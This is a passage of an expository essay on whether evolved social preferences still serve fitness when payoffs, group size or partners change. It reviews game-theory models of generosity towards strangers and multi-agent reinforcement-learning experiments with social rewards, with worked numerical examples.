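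Sorg and colleagues found a similar dependence on the learner's limits in simulated agents. They varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan in the grid with three corridors, this time letting it see where the worm was. At intermediate planning depths, an added reward for neglected actions helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. At a depth of eight steps or more, the agent could plan all the way to the worm wherever it was, and no added reward improved on rewarding eating alone. They searched for a separate reward at each depth, so they did not measure what a far-sighted agent would lose by keeping a short-sighted agent's reward.

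### Rewards that selection cannot tell apart

Selection cannot favour either of two rewards if both produce the same behaviour in every condition a population meets, even if they would produce different behaviour elsewhere. Which one evolves makes no difference if they are equivalent everywhere. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, for example, multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes none of the agent's choices. But if the rewards are equivalent only in the conditions the population has met, the one that evolves may fail to serve fitness when conditions change.

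Suppose everybody in an isolated village helps everybody else and meets them again. Some villagers enjoy anyone's gains, while others enjoy the gains only of people who have helped them before. Both groups help all their neighbours, so they do equally well. Then a road opens and travellers pass through. The villagers who enjoy anyone's gains feed the travellers and get nothing back, while the others keep their food.

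A few travellers in the past would have made little difference to this. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 was with a traveller, helping lowered the helper's fitness by 1 unit, and an exchange between neighbours raised each one's fitness by 2. The more generous villagers would have lost an average of 0.001 units per encounter, about a two-thousandth of their gain from a single exchange. Selection against them would have been very weak, and in a small village chance could easily have outweighed it.

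Which reward the villagers evolve may then depend on which mutation came first, or on which reward is simpler to build. Enjoying anyone's gains requires only noticing that someone is better off, while enjoying the gains of past helpers also requires remembering who helped. If simpler rewards evolve more readily, the villagers are more likely to end up enjoying anyone's gains, the reward that fails with travellers. This is plausible, but the argument shows only that selection could leave a population with a reward that fails when conditions change, not how likely it is to have done so.

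A second experiment by Sorg and colleagues shows how much the choice between two such rewards can matter. In one world, the Dark Room, the agent had to forage in a grid with two central squares that it could not tell apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going into the dark squares and coming out on the side it had entered, because its model of the world predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In another world, Windy, a fan usually blew the agent back when it tried to cross one of the squares. In both worlds, the efficient route to the food was the long way round.

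The researchers searched each world for the best mix of three rewards. One was for eating, one was for actions the agent had rarely tried, and one depended on how badly the agent had been predicting what would happen. Both winning mixes put a large penalty on places where its predictions were poor. They then tried each winning mix in the other world:

| Reward the agent learned from | Worms per 10,000 steps, Dark Room | Worms per 10,000 steps, Windy |
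|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 138 | 335 |
| Best mix found for Dark Room | 895 | 782 |
| Best mix found for Windy | 896 | 806 |
| (Optimal behaviour) | 903 | 826 |

This is a reward transfer test, although with a single agent and a reward found by computer search. In the Dark Room, the two mixes differed by one worm in almost 900, which is within the margin of error, so selection there could not have distinguished them. In Windy, the agent collected 24 fewer worms with the Dark Room mix than with the mix found for that world. The two mixes were therefore no longer equivalent, but the loss was only about 3%, and the agent still collected more than twice as many worms with the Dark Room mix as with the plain reward for eating.

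People who expect evolved rewards to fail can answer that an agent benefits in both worlds from avoiding places it cannot predict, so the proxy never really stopped tracking fitness. A harder test would put the food inside the dark squares, where the penalty for poor predictions might keep the agent from eating at all. Sorg and colleagues present their result as a small, preliminary illustration that general-purpose rewards may be robust. The result does show that two rewards can be indistinguishable in one world and differ in the next without either failing badly.

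### The mismatch hypothesis

Most of the argument about social rewards concerns people. In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, which that player can share with another, who has no say. Many players give some away even when the game is anonymous and the two will not deal with each other again. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review explanations for this, including the mismatch hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people's social preferences evolved in small groups of relatives and stable partners, where helping usually brought some benefit in return. Players in the laboratory have the same preferences, but the stranger cannot return the favour. On this view, generosity to strangers is like a taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when both were scarce but can be harmful when they are plentiful.

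Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, divides researchers on this question into two camps. One holds that people evolved a capacity for genuine altruism, and gives a large role to competition between groups. The other explains cooperation through the decisions of individuals. Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, belong to the second. Other researchers had described costly cooperation with anonymous strangers as an adaptive trait that evolved by group selection. Burnham and Johnson argue "exactly the opposite", that the behaviour is maladaptive and evolved by individual selection.

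Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, criticize the idea that generosity in one-shot experimental games comes from cultural group selection, in which groups whose norms favour cooperation outcompete other groups. They conclude that the experiments reveal limits in the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists commonly use. These models often assume that players who understand that a game is one-shot will act on that fact. If motives for helping also respond to things such as a friendly voice or a feeling of being watched, a player could understand the rules perfectly and still give money away.

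Raihani and Bshary report that critics of the mismatch hypothesis doubt that our ancestors lived without one-shot encounters. Hunter-gatherers probably met strangers through trade and feuds, and had reason to learn when helping would go unrewarded. People today also give less when nobody is watching or when a relationship is about to end, so they can evidently tell when generosity is less likely to be rewarded. If encounters with strangers were common and recognizable, selection should have removed generosity towards strangers.

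### A bet on meeting again

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) answer this objection with a model in which one-shot encounters are common and agents recognize most of them. Their explanation for generosity is that an agent can lose far more by mistaking a future partner for a stranger than by being generous to a stranger.

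Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the other person 3. Some dealings last ten rounds, with a partner who helps first and afterwards copies whatever the other did last. Cooperating throughout earns 2 a round, or 20. Defecting earns 3 in the first round, when the partner still helps, and nothing afterwards. In a repeated dealing, cooperating therefore gains 17 over defecting. In a one-shot dealing it loses 1, the cost of helping. If $p$ is the chance that the dealing will be repeated, cooperating pays when

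$$17p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{18}$$

A person who is 90% sure of never seeing the other again should still help. More generally, with cost $c$, benefit $b$ and $n$ rounds, cooperating pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{(n-1)(b-c)}$$

The numerator is what the helper loses in the first act of help, and the denominator is what each of two cooperating partners gains in the remaining rounds. With five rounds, the threshold rises to 1 in 8, and with two rounds to 1 in 2. It also rises if partners are unreliable. If only half the potential long-term partners would cooperate, the threshold in the ten-round case doubles to 1 in 9.

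The simulations ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents each. The program paired agents at random and assigned each pair either a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round of a repeated game, there was a fixed probability of another round. An agent could either defect throughout or cooperate first and then copy its partner. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring sometimes inherited a slightly altered rule.

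Agents did not know whether a game was one-shot or repeated. Each saw a single number that summarized every clue about its partner and the situation, such as an accent or a meeting far from home. Higher numbers were more common in repeated games, but the two distributions overlapped. In the first set of simulations, agents combined this number with the true frequency of one-shot games and correctly calculated which kind was more likely. They inherited one probability of cooperating when they concluded that a game was one-shot and another when they concluded that it was repeated. In the first generation, agents that believed a game was one-shot almost never cooperated.

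That changed as the populations evolved. In the following examples, helping cost 1 and gave 3, and half of all games were one-shot. The third column applies the formula above, assuming that partners in repeated games cooperate:

| Average length of a repeated game | Chance that a game believed to be one-shot is repeated | Chance above which cooperating pays | Evolved rate of cooperation in games believed to be one-shot |
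|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

In every row, the agents' belief is probably right, but cooperating is still the better choice. Its advantage is smallest in the last row, which may be why those agents evolved to cooperate only about half the time.

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe that a game would be repeated could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that a game was one-shot. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Selection had reduced defection in repeated games, the more harmful error, by allowing more cooperation in one-shot games.

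The result held up fairly well. Delton and colleagues varied the share of one-shot games from 10% to 90%, and think that even 10% is probably about ten times too high for our hunter-gatherer ancestors. Cooperation in one-shot games still evolved when agents defected by accident in one of every 20 attempts to cooperate and their partners never forgave a defection. Where it failed to evolve, repeated cooperation usually wasn't worthwhile either. Across the first set of simulations, the chance that a repeated game continued explained about a third of the variation in how generous agents became, while how easily agents could tell the two kinds of game apart explained about 1%.

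The model therefore removes the weakest premise of the mismatch hypothesis, since generosity towards strangers could have evolved even if our ancestors met many of them and usually recognized them as strangers. Critics dispute the model's assumption that cooperating is the best response to a repeated game. The agents in the model also follow a rule for acting and don't learn from rewards during their lives, so the result bears on social rewards only if people follow such a rule because they like helping. Delton and colleagues do suggest that evolution may have produced motives that cause generosity even without an apparent prospect of gain.

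### A good bet then, a cost now

Writers on evolutionary mismatch often fail to separate the claim that generosity towards strangers raised fitness on average when it evolved from the claim that it lowers fitness now. Delton and colleagues support the first claim. Their simulations never move evolved agents into a world where repeated games are rarer, so they provide no direct evidence that generosity lowers fitness under those conditions.

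The ten-round example shows what would happen if such a change occurred. Suppose the chance of repetition falls to 1 in 100 while people go on helping everyone. An encounter then changes a helper's payoff, compared with defecting, by an average of

$$0.01 \times 17 - 0.99 \times 1 = -0.82$$

If the chance of repetition fell by less, from 99% to 10%, cooperating would still gain 0.8 per encounter. The disposition produces a net loss only when the chance drops below 1 in 18. Showing that modern people meet many more strangers than their ancestors did isn't enough to establish such a loss, because some of those strangers become colleagues, customers or neighbours.

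The loss also depends on how far people continue to respond to clues. Agents in the second set of simulations cooperated in 60% of one-shot games and 99% of repeated ones. If the clues stayed as informative as before, agents like these, using the same rule for reading them, would lose about 0.59 per encounter to one-shot partners and gain about 0.17 from the rest. Their net loss of about 0.43 would be roughly half that of people who help everyone.

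Raihani and Bshary distinguish whether helping strangers was adaptive in the past from whether it is adaptive now. In the mismatch hypothesis, preferences evolved for dealing with known partners, and helping strangers brings no benefit. In the account based on harmful errors, the disposition to help evolved partly for dealing with strangers and was beneficial on average. Raihani and Bshary classify helping in an anonymous one-shot laboratory game as non-adaptive under both accounts, so generosity in the laboratory can't show which account is right. Delton's agents also lose 1 each time they help a one-shot partner, but they still have more offspring than agents that refuse to take the risk.

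Losing money in a game is also different from losing fitness, since a player who gives away a few dollars will probably have as many children as one who keeps them. To show that the disposition to be generous to strangers is maladaptive now, as Burnham and Johnson claim, researchers would need evidence that generous people leave fewer descendants than they would if they gave strangers less. They would have to count everything generosity brings over a lifetime, including partners and reputation.

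The figure of −0.82 also depends on the assumption that people keep helping at the same rate however many strangers fail to return. An agent that learns from its social reward may find other ways to get that reward, and those who think evolved social preferences still serve fitness base their argument on this flexibility.

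## The view that evolved social preferences carry over to new conditions

Researchers who expect evolved social preferences to keep serving fitness give different reasons. Some think our ancestors met strangers so often that selection acted directly on generosity towards them. Others think people inherited a readiness to learn local rules, which change when conditions do. Economists have worked out which preferences selection favours under stated assumptions, so it is possible to calculate when a preference carries over.

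### Strangers in the ancestral past

Many people repay a stranger's kindness, or pay to punish someone who has broken a norm of fairness, even when they can expect nothing in return. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, call this strong reciprocity and argue that it is an adaptation. If it were a mistake left over from a time when people dealt mostly with familiar partners, selfish people would do better wherever one-shot dealings were common, and strong reciprocators would become rarer.

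Their argument about the past doesn't require that people often met somebody only once. It requires that the chance of meeting again was often too low for cooperation to pay. They consider two players who cooperate until one of them defects and never cooperate afterwards. Cooperation pays if the chance of a further round, after each round, is above

$$p_0 = \frac{t}{(g-d)+t}$$

where $g$ is each player's payoff per round when both cooperate, $d$ is the payoff when both defect, and $t$ is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator. If helping costs 1 and gives the other player 3, then $g$ is 2, $d$ is 0 and $t$ is 1, so the threshold is 1 in 3. If the help is worth only 1.2, the threshold rises to 5 in 6. In a famine, when keeping one's food may decide who survives, $t$ is enormous and almost no chance of meeting again is high enough.

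Fehr and Henrich conclude that our ancestors needed to recognize when the chance of meeting a partner again was too low to make cooperation worthwhile. Selection would have favoured people who defected when that chance was, say, one in five. Such people should have no trouble defecting on a partner they will certainly never meet again, so people's generosity in one-shot dealings needs another explanation.

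Most of the evidence that such dealings were common comes from recent hunter-gatherers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the most severe droughts came about twice a century, so the average person lived through one. In the drought of 1952, seven groups converged on a water hole that many had not used in living memory and were unlikely to use again. An adult with mature children had about 24 trading partners, and in hard times families travelled up to 200 kilometres to stay with one, sharing food and water with everyone in the partner's camp. To keep up these partnerships, people had to travel across an area of at least 10,000 square kilometres, where they could easily meet more than a thousand others. In Australia, nearly all Aboriginal groups had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to camp and usually killed those who did not perform them.

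The rituals are good evidence that people met strangers and that these meetings mattered. The population figures are weaker evidence because they show how many people someone could have met, but not how often they dealt with each other or whether they met again. Fehr and Henrich acknowledge that the evidence is not systematic and call their conclusions preliminary. They also point out that recent foragers lived in the poor environments that farmers had left them. Foragers in richer places formed denser societies, where people presumably met more strangers.

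All this is strong evidence against the simple mismatch hypothesis, in which strangers were too rare to matter. It is weaker evidence against the model by Delton and colleagues, in which generosity can evolve even when half of all dealings are one-shot. But Fehr and Henrich point out that strangers could be dangerous, which the model leaves out. Raiding parties sometimes travelled hundreds of miles to steal and to abduct women. In the ten-round example from the previous section, turning away a future partner loses 17 and helping a stranger loses 1, so helping is the better choice when the chance of a repeated dealing is above 1 in 18. If the average loss from trusting a stranger were 20, because some were raiders, the chance would have to be above 54%. However, people in a camp could stay on guard until they knew a visitor's intentions and then be generous, so the danger better explains why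 they would be wary of strangers than why they would be ungenerous to them.

Fehr and Henrich's comparison with other primates is less convincing. Chimpanzees also have a long history of living in small groups, yet they attack strangers at the borders of their territory, and primates in unnaturally large zoo groups don't mistake strangers for partners. But Fehr and Henrich also report that unrelated primates cooperate far less than unrelated people do, so these primates have little inclination to help that they could misapply to strangers.

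### Competition between groups

If generosity to strangers is not a mistake, something must have favoured it, and Fehr and Henrich think competition between groups is a good candidate. People learn norms from those around them, so different groups can settle on different norms. Generosity can then spread through cultural group selection, because it helps a group outcompete others even if the recipient never returns it.

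Within each group, generous people do worse than their selfish neighbours, but punishment makes this difficulty easier to overcome. A cooperator loses fitness with every act of help, while a punisher loses it only when somebody defects. If each act of helping or punishing lowers fitness by 1 unit, and one interaction in 100 involves a defector, helping lowers fitness by 1 unit per interaction and punishing by an average of 0.01. Selection within the group against punishers is then very weak, so less competition between groups is needed to outweigh it. Fehr and Henrich describe a simulation by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson in which group competition sustained cooperation in large groups this way, but not without punishment.

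Cultural norms may then change which genes selection favours. In a model by Henrich and Boyd, even a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep a norm of cooperating and punishing those who don't stable. Once such a norm has spread, people who are inclined to cooperate avoid punishment, so genetic selection within the group also favours them. Gintis proposed that cooperation could also evolve through threats to a whole group, such as war or famine. Members then have little reason to help for the sake of later repayment, because the group may not survive. Groups with many strong reciprocators survive such threats more often, but selfish members do better within each group, so both types persist.

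A preference with this history evolved partly for dealings with people who don't repay, so meeting more of them would not by itself make it fail. But its success would still depend on other conditions. If cooperating was advantageous because others punished defectors, it loses that advantage where nobody punishes. If generosity spread because generous groups survived famines, generous people still give up just as much after the famines stop, but their generosity no longer helps the group survive. And a preference can help the group while leaving a generous member worse off than a selfish one, as in the Cleanup game, where agents could raise the group's score by cleaning while others ate the apples.

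*Super-additive cooperation* finds that neither repeated dealings nor group competition reliably supports cooperation by itself when individuals can choose how much to help, not just whether to help. This casts doubt on explanations that rely on only one of them.

### Learning the local rule

According to the norm psychology hypothesis, people inherited the ability to learn how to behave from their own society. Zefferman (2013) explains the reasoning in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. Norms in ancestral groups varied so much and changed so often that people could hardly have adapted genetically to any particular one. Individuals who were good at learning and following the prevailing norms did better. People today would then be generous to strangers where local norms call for it.

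A readiness to conform lets behaviour change within a generation, without any change in what people inherit, but only as fast as the norm changes. If a new road brings the first travellers to a village, people who feed everyone because it is the custom will go on losing food until the custom changes. Conformity therefore serves fitness in new conditions only if the norms also adapt, for example because people copy their more successful neighbours.

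Zefferman supports the hypothesis with a revised version of the Delton model. In the original, an agent that classified a game as one-shot defected in every round, even if the game turned out to be repeated. Zefferman replicated the simulations with the same 750 combinations of payoffs, game lengths, shares of one-shot games and clues, then gave agents other ways to behave.

In one version, agents that expected a one-shot game defected in the first round but began to cooperate when they found that the game continued. In the ten-round example, where helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, cooperating throughout with a partner that copies earns 20 points and always defecting earns 3. An agent that repents gains 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second while its partner retaliates, and gains 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 18. Mistaking a repeated game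 for a one-shot game now loses the agent 2 points instead of 17, so helping in the first round is the better choice only if the chance of repetition is above 1 in 3. In the simulations, these agents generally evolved to cooperate less in one-shot games than agents in the original model did.

In another version, the agents that defected first were less patient. They cooperated in the second round, but if the partner then defected, they never cooperated again. Zefferman also gave 5% of the initial population a more forgiving rule for games they expected to be repeated, under which they retaliated only after two defections in a row. In the ten-round game, the rules earn the following payoffs:

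| Agent's rule | With a copier | With a forgiving partner | With a hesitant partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier: helps first, then copies | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Forgiving: helps first, retaliates after two defections in a row | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Hesitant: defects once, then cooperates until the partner defects | 5 | 21 | 18 |

Forgiving agents do as well as copiers with most partners and much better with hesitant ones, so they tend to replace the copiers. Once the copiers are gone, helping in the first round loses its advantage, because a hesitant agent earns more than a forgiving one with either kind of partner. In the simulations, cooperation in one-shot games fell well below its initial level under all 750 combinations and almost disappeared under most of them. Agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game would be repeated.

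Zefferman also calculated what happens when agents get no clues, for 250 combinations of benefit, game length and proportion of one-shot games. With the original rules, a population that helped in the first round could resist invasion by defectors in about 85% of the combinations. This fell to 64% with repentant agents as the alternative, and to zero with hesitant and forgiving agents.

These results refute the idea that repeated dealings are enough to make people generous at a first meeting. They do not refute the claim that selection can favour such generosity when mistaking a long relationship for a short one is harmful. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, reply that their model predicts all of Zefferman's results, including those of a fourth simulation in his published version. If defecting first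 is best even in a long relationship, an agent loses nothing by making that mistake. They add that they assumed reciprocity already existed and set out to show how uncertainty affects it, not how it began.

The reply is sound but limited. The argument from harmful mistakes still depends on which rules our ancestors followed, because someone who can make amends after an unfriendly first meeting does not lose a lifetime of cooperation. Zefferman's simulations can't show which rules our ancestors followed, because he chose the rules himself, and he points out that the right mix of new ones could displace any winner. His hesitant agents also cooperate with each other from the second round on, so only generosity at the first meeting disappears.

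Zefferman treats the variety of outcomes as the evidence for norm psychology. Groups with the same payoffs can settle on different habits, so individuals do best by learning the local one. Competition between groups may favour the more generous habits. For example, suppose the recipient of help gains eight times what the helper loses, half of all games are one-shot, and a repeated game has an even chance of continuing after each round. An isolated group is equally likely to settle on copying or on repentance, but copiers earn more overall, so a group of copiers should outcompete a group of repenters.

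### A preference with a fixed weight

Zefferman's agents inherit rules of behaviour, whereas *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models the evolution of preferences. Individuals meet in pairs and do whatever maximizes their own utility, without being able to observe each other's preferences. Selection acts on the payoffs they receive. The outcome depends on how assortative the matching is, measured by an index $\sigma$, which is the chance that a rare mutant meets another individual with the same mutation. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 when siblings interact.

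They find that selection favours a utility of the form

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

- $\pi(x,y)$ is the individual's payoff from doing $x$ when the partner does $y$.
- $\pi(x,x)$ is the payoff the individual would get if the partner did $x$ as well.
- $\kappa$ is the weight on that second payoff. An individual with $\kappa = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\kappa = 1$ does whatever would be best if everyone did the same.

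The weight that evolves is $\kappa = \sigma$. A rare mutant that does $x$ among residents that do $y$ meets a resident with probability $1-\sigma$ and another mutant with probability $\sigma$, so its average payoff is $(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y) + \sigma\,\pi(x,x)$. This is the same formula with $\sigma$ in place of $\kappa$. Residents whose weight equals $\sigma$ already do what would earn a mutant the most, so a mutant can at best equal them.

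In a donation game, each of two players can pay $c$ to give the other $b$. Helping costs the player $c$ whatever the partner does, and this loss counts with weight $1-\kappa$. If both helped, each would gain $b-c$, and this gain counts with weight $\kappa$. The net value of helping is therefore

$$-(1-\kappa)\,c + \kappa\,(b-c) = \kappa b - c$$

and the player helps when $\kappa > c/b$. The behaviour that selection favours follows the same rule with the current $\sigma$ in place of $\kappa$. For a player whose weight of 0.5 evolved when $\sigma$ was 0.5, and a cost of 1, the two compare as follows:

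| Benefit of help | Current $\sigma$ | What the player does | What selection now favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | helps | helping |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | refuses | refusing |
| 3 | 0.4 | helps | helping |
| 3 | 0 | helps | refusing |

When the benefit falls to 1.5, the player stops helping without further evolution, because its utility includes payoffs. Its utility does not include the matching process, so a player who knew that partners now came at random would still help, because selection fixed the weight under the old conditions. The same preference can therefore still serve fitness when payoffs change but stop serving it when matching changes.

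But after matching changes, the old weight makes a player help at a loss of fitness only when $c/b$ lies between the new $\sigma$ and that weight, which is why a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 does no harm in the third row. The old weight can also make a player help too little. A weight that evolved under random matching is zero, so the player would refuse to help even if partners had become similar enough for helping to raise its fitness.

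The effect of keeping the old preference also depends on whether one player or the whole population keeps it. If players who all have a weight of 0.5 start meeting at random, they go on helping and each still gains 2 per dealing. A selfish newcomer among them gains 3, so selfishness spreads until nobody helps and everybody gains 0. A single player among helpers would therefore gain 1 more per dealing by being selfish, but if the whole population became selfish, each player would gain 2 less.

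Other researchers have questioned how distinctive the preference is. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, report that it produces almost the same behaviour as ordinary altruism under one way of letting players randomize or take different roles. In the donation game, an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of $\kappa$ also helps when $\kappa b > c$, so the example holds for either preference. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if payoffs are sums of money, this utility depends only on outcomes and so can't explain several regularities in how people play in experiments.

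### When individuals choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, but people often choose whom to deal with, and their preferences affect the choice. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let any two individuals leave their partners for each other if both prefer to. They call a preference dominant if individuals who have it earn, on average, at least as much as those with any rival preference, however common the rival is.

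Neither selfishness nor an equal concern for both partners is dominant in every game. Selfish pairs can get stuck in behaviour that wastes part of what they could earn together. Individuals who care only about the total avoid this waste, but they may accept a bad share of the total. Any fixed weight in between, like the flatmate's 0.4, puts its owner at a disadvantage in at least one game.

Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that do better. An individual of the first kind, which they call morally constrained selfish, puts the largest joint payoff first and tries to maximize its own share only after that. The second kind, called parochial efficient, has the utility

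$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(a,a') + \pi(a',a) & \text{if the partner has the same preference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the individual's own action and $a'$ is the partner's. Parochial individuals gain utility only from dealing with their own kind, so they seek each other out, and once together they maximize what they earn as a pair. If one of them accepts a smaller share, the rest goes to another parochial individual, and the preference as a whole loses nothing.

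When individuals can see each other's preferences, both kinds are dominant in every symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions. They therefore carry over to new payoffs better than a fixed weight does. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 1.2. A player with Alger and Weibull's utility and a weight of 0.5 does not help. Two parochial individuals help each other and gain 0.2 each, and they stop only if the benefit to the recipient falls below the helper's loss.

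When preferences are hidden, morally constrained individuals can lose their advantage, because they may stay in a bad match for fear that a new partner could have a different preference and behave badly. Wang and Wu find that parochial individuals remain dominant. A parochial individual gets no utility from a partner with a different preference, so it risks nothing by leaving for someone who might be of its own kind. In a stable outcome, individuals carry visible labels and deal only with others who share their label. Any group that may contain parochial individuals also earns the largest joint payoff available.

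Parochial individuals lose this protection when they can no longer choose their partners. Suppose individuals in a donation game are paired at random and cannot see each other's preferences. A parochial individual's utility then depends only on the case where its partner is of its own kind, and in that case helping raises their joint payoff by $b-c$. The individual therefore helps every partner, however small the chance that the partner is of its own kind, and loses $c$ each time the partner is an outsider.

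## What happens when payoffs, group size or partners change

Alger and Weibull's fixed weight and Wang and Wu's parochial preference each still serve fitness under some changes but not others. The same is true of much simpler rewards, and a single game can show why.

In a public-goods game, each of $N$ players has 1 unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The game multiplies all contributions by $m$ and shares the result equally among the players, including those who contributed nothing. Player $i$ gets

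$$\pi_i = 1 - c_i + \frac{m}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the player contributes and 0 otherwise. A contributor gives up 1 unit, gets $m/N$ back and raises everybody else's payoff by $m/N$. When $m$ is between 1 and $N$, the game is a social dilemma.

### Three rewards that agree until something changes

Suppose the players learn from their payoff plus one of three intrinsic rewards:

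- The sum-based reward is 0.2 times the sum of the other players' payoffs.
- The mean-based reward is 0.8 times the mean of the other players' payoffs.
- The act-based reward is 0.95 for contributing, whatever comes of it.

The net reward for contributing, in the same order, is

$$\frac{m}{N}-1+0.2\,(N-1)\,\frac{m}{N}, \qquad \frac{m}{N}-1+0.8\,\frac{m}{N}, \qquad \frac{m}{N}-1+0.95$$

A player contributes when this figure is positive, and what the others do makes no difference to it.

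| Conditions | Sum-based | Mean-based | Act-based | Payoff each if all contribute (1 if nobody does) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N=5$, $m=3$ | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.55 | 3 |
| $N=50$, $m=5$ | +0.08 | −0.82 | +0.05 | 5 |
| $N=5$, $m=0.75$ | −0.73 | −0.73 | +0.10 | 0.75 |

If the first row is the selection environment and selection acted on the group's total, as it did for the shared reward network in Wang's Cleanup experiment, then all three rewards have the same fitness because they all lead everyone to contribute. In groups of five, the sum-based and mean-based rewards are the same function, because with four other players 0.2 times the sum equals 0.8 times the mean. No change in the payoffs could make them behave differently at that group size.

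The two agents behave differently in a group of 50, where one contribution raises the payoffs of 49 other players by 0.1 each. The sum-based agent counts all 49 gains and contributes. The mean-based agent counts only the average gain of 0.1, which is worth 0.08 to it, and withholds. A group made up entirely of mean-based agents therefore ends up with 1 each, when they could have had 5 each if all had contributed.

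In the third row, contributing wastes a quarter of what the players put in. Both payoff-based agents stop contributing, as they should. The act-based agents keep contributing, and each is left with 0.75.

The act-based agents are a clear case of misgeneralization. Each collects 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70 of its own reward, compared with 1 if nobody contributed, while its payoff falls. The mean-based agents in the large group lose far more payoff, but they also get less of their own reward than they could. Each gets 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 when everyone withholds, compared with 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 if everyone contributed. Withholding still earns each agent the most reward whatever the others do, because its concern for them has become too weak to remove the dilemma.

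The sum-based reward gives the right result in all three rows, but it fails with five players and $m=2$. Its net reward for contributing is then −0.28, so everyone withholds, even though they would double their payoffs if they all contributed. The example shows that rewards which agree in one setting can fail in another, but it uses numbers that make the rewards disagree, so it doesn't show how often evolved rewards fail this way.

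### Larger groups

Experiments with learning agents bear on each of these changes, but in nearly all of them researchers set the social reward by hand. Many of these rewards are mean-based. One comes from social value orientation, the psychologists' term for how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built this preference into learning agents. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write it as

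$$\hat r_i = r_i \cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's extrinsic reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the others' and $\theta_i$ is the agent's orientation. An agent at 0° is selfish, and one at 45° gives equal weight to its own reward and the others' average. In the public-goods game, such an agent contributes when $(m/N)(1+\tan\theta) > 1$. With five players and $m=3$, any orientation above 34° is enough. With 50 players and $m=5$, it takes 84°. An agent at 75°, one of the more prosocial settings that Madhushani and colleagues used, would contribute in the small group and withhold in the large one.

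Whether a larger group weakens a social reward also depends on who benefits from each player's help. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of their reward players can keep, passing the rest to others, while all still prefer to cooperate. In one of their games, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit, and the other players share a gain of 3 equally. Each player can keep at most three quarters of their reward in a group of two, three sevenths in a group of five, and about 6% in a group of 50.

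In another of their games, the whole gain of 3 goes to a single neighbour. If each player passes reward only to the player who helps it, all of them can keep three quarters of their own reward in a group of any size. Each then has a stake in the one player it can help. So a reward that depends on the people someone affects should carry over to larger groups better than one that depends on the average member. This analysis assumes that players always choose what is best for them, and it did not use learning agents.

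Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied learning agents in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that also supplies unfamiliar partners for testing. In Commons Harvest, its version of the Harvest game, they rewarded agents only for their own apples, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. In all five runs, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing. Groups of five to seven quickly ate every apple, so none grew back and the total harvest collapsed.

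An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple, but the entire group shares the loss of future apples. The picker's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows. A selfish reward therefore worked well in small groups and failed in larger ones. If agents had evolved in groups of up to four, selection would have done little to favor concern for others, and agents with the resulting reward would have stripped the field in a group of seven.

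The researchers then made the seven agents share part of their rewards and increased that part in steps as training continued. The left column of the next table shows how much another agent's apple is worth to an agent at each step, if its own apple is worth 1. The totals are averages over five runs.

| Value of another agent's apple | Group total, Commons Harvest | Group total, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
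| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, agents needed to value another's apple at about 0.4, and higher values made no clear difference. In Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, the total collected peaked at 0.5, a value that did well in both games. Agents given 0.4 because it was enough in Commons Harvest would have collected about 10% less in Clean Up than the best group there, though with only five runs this difference could be chance.

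How strong a social reward must be also depends on what the agents have already learned. Willis and colleagues began with selfish groups to make cooperation hard to reach. When they began instead with agents that had only played alone, a slightly weaker social reward was enough, but learning took longer. A reward moved to new conditions might therefore work for newcomers but be too weak to change agents that have learned to strip the field.

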